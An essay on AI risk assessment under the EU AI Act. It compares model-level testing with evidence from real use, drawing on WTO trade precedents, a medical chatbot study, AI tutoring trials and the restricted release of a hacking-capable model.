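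None of the Act's high-risk duties apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Companies also have to work out whether the duties will apply to them. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *When is AI ‘high-risk’?*, reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026, and says the answer is rarely straightforward.

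### Probability, potential and the missing dose

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. For food risks, the Appellate Body insisted on the weaker word "potential", so a food-safety assessor could rely on a real possibility of harm from misuse without knowing how often misuse occurs. A provider applying the AI Act's definition needs at least a rough idea of how often it occurs. In this respect the Act is closer to the SPS Agreement's stricter test for pests and plant diseases.

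The difference between the two definitions matters less than it first appears to, because they serve different purposes. In the hormones case, a government needed a risk assessment to defend its ban. The AI Act already lists recruitment software as high-risk, and a regulator does not have to prove a probability of harm before the duties apply. Probability matters mainly in the provider's own risk management and when a provider claims an exemption because its system poses no significant risk. Providers cannot claim that exemption for a listed system that profiles people, such as software that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics.

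Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue that policy goals mattered more than evidence when the Commission chose which uses to list as high-risk in its 2021 proposal. The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. For systems that assess students, it cited three cases of discrimination, in Texas, the United Kingdom and Ireland, but gave no statistics on how common such harms were. Grozdanovski and De Cooman contrast this with the EU Court of Justice's 2011 *Monsanto* judgment on genetically modified maize, which held that protective measures cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The Act therefore requires companies to study real use, although its drafters had little data of that kind when they wrote the list.

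Hormones also differ in substance from much of what the AI Act covers. Toxicologists can relate the dose of a drug to its effect, but violations of rights have no such relation. Grozdanovski and De Cooman quote the legal scholar Claudia Quelle, who observed that nobody can set the highest permissible impact on privacy at "2.5 'mg' per data subject per year".

With zeranol, average residues in muscle under good practice were 350 times lower than the safe level, so a farmer could get the dose badly wrong before anyone came to harm. Discrimination in hiring has no comparable safety margin, and nobody can say how far recruiters could neglect their reviews before the outcome became unfair. The analogy is still useful, because this difference makes evidence about use more important for AI.

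The lack of a dose also means that assessors have to make choices that measurement cannot settle. Orwat and colleagues list several, including which idea of fairness to use, how to combine different harms into one score and how much risk to accept. They add that existing discrimination law was mostly written for judges, who decide after the event on the facts of one case, and is hard to turn into general standards that a company can apply in advance. This is a serious practical objection to contextual assessment, because the more an assessment depends on the setting, the less of it a provider with a thousand customers can cover in a single document before the first sale.

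### The Council of Europe's method

One response is to examine the setting separately, and to do so again when it changes. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a method along these lines called HUDERIA, which assesses the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA is non-binding guidance, but it accompanies the Council's Framework Convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI risks.

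HUDERIA begins with an analysis of context that separates risk factors into three groups. Application factors concern what the system is for and whom it affects. For the hiring software, these include the importance of a job to the applicant. Design and development factors concern how the makers built the system, including the data they used. The software's 30 per cent error rate for people with career gaps is one such factor. Deployment factors concern the conditions in which an organisation uses the system, such as recruiters reading a quarter of the applications.

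Assessors then consult people whom the system may affect and judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility, and probability. They revisit the assessment as circumstances change. This approach fits the "not only … but also" structure of paragraph 187 fairly well. Software tests are still considered under design, but a good result there does not settle the questions about deployment. However, HUDERIA, like the AI Act, includes probability among its criteria, so it does not adopt the Appellate Body's lower threshold.

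### Trade law beyond food and pests

A lawyer could object that this argument relies on the SPS Agreement, which does not cover a rule about hiring software. The nearest WTO treaty is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which governs mandatory requirements for products and expressly excludes SPS measures. In 2021, the European Union notified its draft AI Act to the committee that oversees this treaty. The treaty is still an imperfect fit because it applies to goods, and a company that provides AI over the internet may be supplying a service, which falls under different rules.

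Article 2.2 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids product rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting health or safety, "taking account of the risks non-fulfilment would create". Relevant considerations in assessing those risks include scientific and technical information, related processing technology and the "intended end-uses of products".

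Under this treaty, too, assessing risk includes considering what people do with a product outside the laboratory. But "intended end-uses" is closer to the AI Act's intended purpose than to misuse, and the treaty has no counterpart to the references to inspection and control on which the Appellate Body relied in 1998. The words "inter alia" leave the list open, so a government could argue that foreseeable misuse belongs on it. The treaty also has no equivalent of Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement, so a government need not base its rule on a risk assessment. The complaining country normally has to show that the rule is more restrictive than necessary, often by proposing a less restrictive alternative that would work as well.

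The question of misuse can come up again at that point, as it did in a dispute over asbestos. France had banned asbestos, and Canada argued that people could handle it safely under "controlled use". In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban under the GATT's general trade rules, without relying on the SPS Agreement. The panel had found it doubtful that controlled use was effective in practice, particularly in the building trade and among do-it-yourself enthusiasts, and the Appellate Body agreed that France could not reasonably be expected to rely on it.

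The asbestos case is arguably a better precedent for AI than the hormones case, because a company that opposes a strict rule will often propose instructions and human review as the milder alternative. A government could answer that customers do not follow the instructions, but it would still need evidence. It would also start from a weaker position than France, since nobody seriously doubted that asbestos causes cancer.

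## The case for testing the AI system itself, and the evidence on where the views part

An assessor can visit an employer and watch recruiters use hiring software. Observing use is much harder with a general-purpose model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because thousands of companies build it into products for purposes its developer never planned. The same model might rank job applicants, tutor children and look for faults in software. People who favour model evaluation argue that nobody can assess all these uses one by one, so it makes sense to test the model they have in common.

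They also argue that some harms are too serious for anyone to wait for evidence from use. A hospital cannot undo a cyberattack the way an employer can reconsider a job application it wrongly rejected, and a developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

Controlled tests are also easier to repeat and compare. Two laboratories can give the same model the same tasks and check each other's results, and a developer can run a test before and after adding a safeguard. Studies of real use take longer, and the product may change before they finish. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a nine-week school trial in Sierra Leone in which the company replaced the model with a newer version after six weeks.

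### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Providers must use standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. These duties have applied since August 2025, while those for high-risk uses have been postponed.

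The Act does not settle how much testing a regulator may demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, approach this through proportionality, a principle that binds EU regulators. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which supervises these models, though they write in a personal capacity. They say that a required evaluation must meet three conditions:

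- It must be suitable, which means that it tells the regulator enough about the risk in question. A suitable test is realistic, sensitive to changes in the model's performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- It must be necessary, so no other test that is at least as informative may impose a lower burden.
- It must be balanced, so its burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

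Their worked example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three tests they compare, shows the model the pieces of code where testers have planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to how security professionals work, and CyberGym covers many more flaws at a higher cost. A regulator could begin with the cheapest test and demand the others only if the first result was worrying or unclear.

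This works because a model that cannot exploit a flaw when someone points it to the right piece of code is unlikely to manage it without help. Success on a test with this hint is much weaker evidence of real-world ability, since real attackers get no such hints.

The hormone studies assumed good veterinary practice, which made harm less likely. HonestCyberEval, by contrast, makes the attacker's job easier than it is in reality, so a reassuring result carries over to harder conditions. A controlled test can therefore rule out a danger if its conditions make that danger more likely than it is in practice. Even then, the testers must get the best performance they can out of the model, because an attacker with better tools might succeed where they failed. The method is also less useful for a hiring system or a medical chatbot, where the worry is that the system will work worse in practice than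 in the test.

Mougan and colleagues accept that risk depends on how a developer releases a model and what others connect it to, and they say an evaluation must take this into account. They therefore disagree with supporters of contextual assessment mostly about whether testers can reproduce enough of a model's setting. They also admit that nobody has worked out how informative a test must be to count as suitable, or how to tell when two tests are equally effective.

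### The demand for better evidence

A separate complaint is that the EU decided what to regulate without enough evidence of any kind. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, who contrasted the Commission's proposal with the court judgment rejecting "purely hypothetical" risk, also examined the public consultations held before the proposal. They found that the Commission disregarded evidence it had gathered on several important points, including whether one law for every sector would prevent AI risks better than separate laws. In their account, the Commission relied mainly on the EU's values and consistency with existing EU law.

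The comparison with the court judgment is limited because that case was about national emergency measures against a genetically modified crop already authorised in the EU, and courts usually give a legislature more freedom when it writes general rules. But the complaint is still serious for a law presented as risk-based, because such a law should match its duties to the probability and severity of harm.

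Parts of the Act do this poorly. The provider of a harmless tool may have to show that it qualifies for an exemption simply because its field is on the high-risk list. The EU's rules on medical devices let a manufacturer justify some risks by the benefits to patients, but the AI Act has no such general test. The threshold for Article 55 is based on how much computation went into a model, although a smaller model can be just as dangerous. This is awkward for supporters of model evaluation, because the duty to test depends on a poor measure of harm. The Commission can amend both the list and the threshold as evidence improves.

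The usual reply is that harms to rights, unlike doses of a hormone, are hard to quantify. Fry (2025) goes further in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, arguing that some AI technologies create such deep uncertainty that nobody can calculate the probability or impact of a bad outcome. If so, a regulator that had to produce a probability before acting could never act on those technologies. There is also something wrong with treating discrimination as acceptable because it is rare.

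This is a good answer to a demand for probabilities, but it does not excuse a regulator from investigating. An employer can still count how many qualified applicants with career gaps its software rejects. The Appellate Body reasoned similarly in paragraph 187.

### Do controlled results predict results in use?

The best evidence on this point comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave them written scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each participant chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

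The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the fourth group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

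In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations, averaged over the three models, compared with 95 per cent when the models saw the full scenario. One reason for the gap is that people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The larger drop came afterwards, when people failed to include the right condition in their answers. This is understandable, since the models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only about a third of them were correct.

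Bean and colleagues also checked whether the usual controlled tests would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found several cases in which a model scored above 80 per cent while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to real people's scores. This weakens the claim that testers can reproduce the setting, because simulating users is one of the cheapest ways to do so.

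Even the ranking of the models may change in conversation. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when tested alone but mentioned a relevant one most often there. The margins of error overlap, so this could be chance, but it casts some doubt on the claim that controlled scores at least allow fair comparisons.

The study has weaknesses. Its data are from August to October 2024, and current models are much more capable. Participants were not ill and did not feel the urgency of a real emergency. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in naming conditions, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was right, which favours longer lists.

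The experiment was itself a controlled test that put no patient at risk. It shows that testing the model alone can miss a serious problem, but also that researchers can find such a problem before release if they include real people in the test, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

Repeating the study with a dozen or more current models would do much to settle the question. If people made better decisions with the models that scored higher when tested alone, regulators could reasonably use those scores to compare products. If the scores had risen since 2024 but people still did no better with the models than with a search engine, regulators would need tests with users. Researchers could then run a follow-up with real patients to check whether written scenarios are realistic enough.

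### Does the setting change the effect?

Three randomised trials of AI tutors gave very different results. Google ran a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers in half of the 48 classrooms built their lessons around its Gemini model. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where struggling students practised on the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland, where half of 30 instructors added an AI assistant to their course websites.

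The trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' results are. According to Google, a gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| Trial | How students got the tutor | How much they used it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | In half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, in pairs, with a teacher leading | 69% reached the planned 12 hours | +0.26 SD in maths |
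| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | One click away during daily remedial maths sessions, over two school years | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in maths per year |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | On the course website for one term | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 SD in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |

The setting may not explain the difference in results, because the products, the students' ages, the subjects and the comparison groups also differed. The comparison classes in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons, while many of those in Tennessee used maths software without an AI tutor. The gains in Tennessee were about what Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from Khan Academy without AI, so we may learn little from them about Khanmigo.

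The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that a tool so few students opened is unlikely to have caused such a large drop in grades. Across all courses the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, and that estimate was less certain. If the whole effect came from the 15 per cent of students who used the assistant, their grades would have had to fall by almost two standard deviations. Students who never used it might have been affected indirectly if, for instance, instructors changed their teaching, but chance differences between the 30 instructors are also a plausible explanation. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students instead of giving them the answer.

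*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial in which instructors designed the AI tools themselves and learning improved by 0.32 SD, measured mostly in supervised exams on paper. This is another reason for caution, because it shows that the university setting does not explain the Maryland result.

Experiments that keep the AI the same and change how people use it are more informative. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering material. Students who had an AI assistant and a structured way of writing prompts scored 0.86 SD higher than those who had only lecture slides, while students with the assistant alone scored 0.09 SD higher. But guidance does not always help. In a larger experiment, 572 University of Nottingham students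 studied Esperanto, and those with ChatGPT did no better than those without it, even when they got brief written advice on how to learn with it.

A controlled comparison can also remove the behaviour that matters most. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. The researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort, answered too quickly or kept switching to other browser tabs. Those exclusions are sensible for measuring how well an AI can teach, but in Tennessee lack of engagement seems to have been the main problem, because students messaged the tutor in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

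The setting probably does change the effect, but these trials don't show by how much. Researchers could measure this by putting two AI tutors in the same schools and randomly assigning classes to use one or the other, either in teacher-led lessons or as an optional extra. If the results depended mostly on how the tutors were used, tests of the software would be a poor basis for approving or rejecting a tutor. If one tutor did better in both uses, those tests would deserve more weight.

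An institution can also study how people use an AI system before exposing everyone to it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's provost asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

### Can anyone act before a model is in use?

A gradual release of that kind is harder to justify when one user could cause great damage. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at hacking, and decided not to release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of organisations that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s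 Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

So a developer can act on evidence it gathers before general release. The quality of that evidence is less clear. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear what role humans played in finding the flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute did some independent testing, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But as Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit, the institute could not determine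 whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. Project Glasswing had led to many more reported vulnerabilities, but its participants were also spending much more to find them. A controlled test can keep spending constant, which is an advantage over evidence from use.

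Epoch AI also discusses the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5, from the rival company OpenAI, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence that the restriction was unnecessary. The two models were not equal at exploiting flaws, and attackers may need time to learn what a new model can do.

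The restriction was also short. On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026), the model's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. A two-month delay that gives software makers time to fix flaws needs less evidence than a permanent ban, because it does less harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

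Anthropic made the decision itself, however, so it does not show that a regulator could have done the same. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as an urgent national security risk. Article 55 gives the EU a legal basis for requiring tests and safeguards, but a regulator relying on it would need access to the model early enough to check the developer's results.

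Better tests could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could give an older and a newer model the same budget to search the same software, which would show whether the newer one is better at finding flaws. They could also test both models on networks with active defenders, the case the AI Security Institute could not resolve.

It is harder to establish whether such tests justify holding a model back, because if a restriction works, the attacks it was meant to prevent never happen. The most useful evidence would come from models that companies released without restrictions. If attacks rose after the release of models that had done well in the tests, but not after the release of weaker ones, regulators would have good reason to act on test results alone. If the test results were unrelated to later attacks, regulators would need to know much more about who uses the models and how well the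 targets defend themselves.
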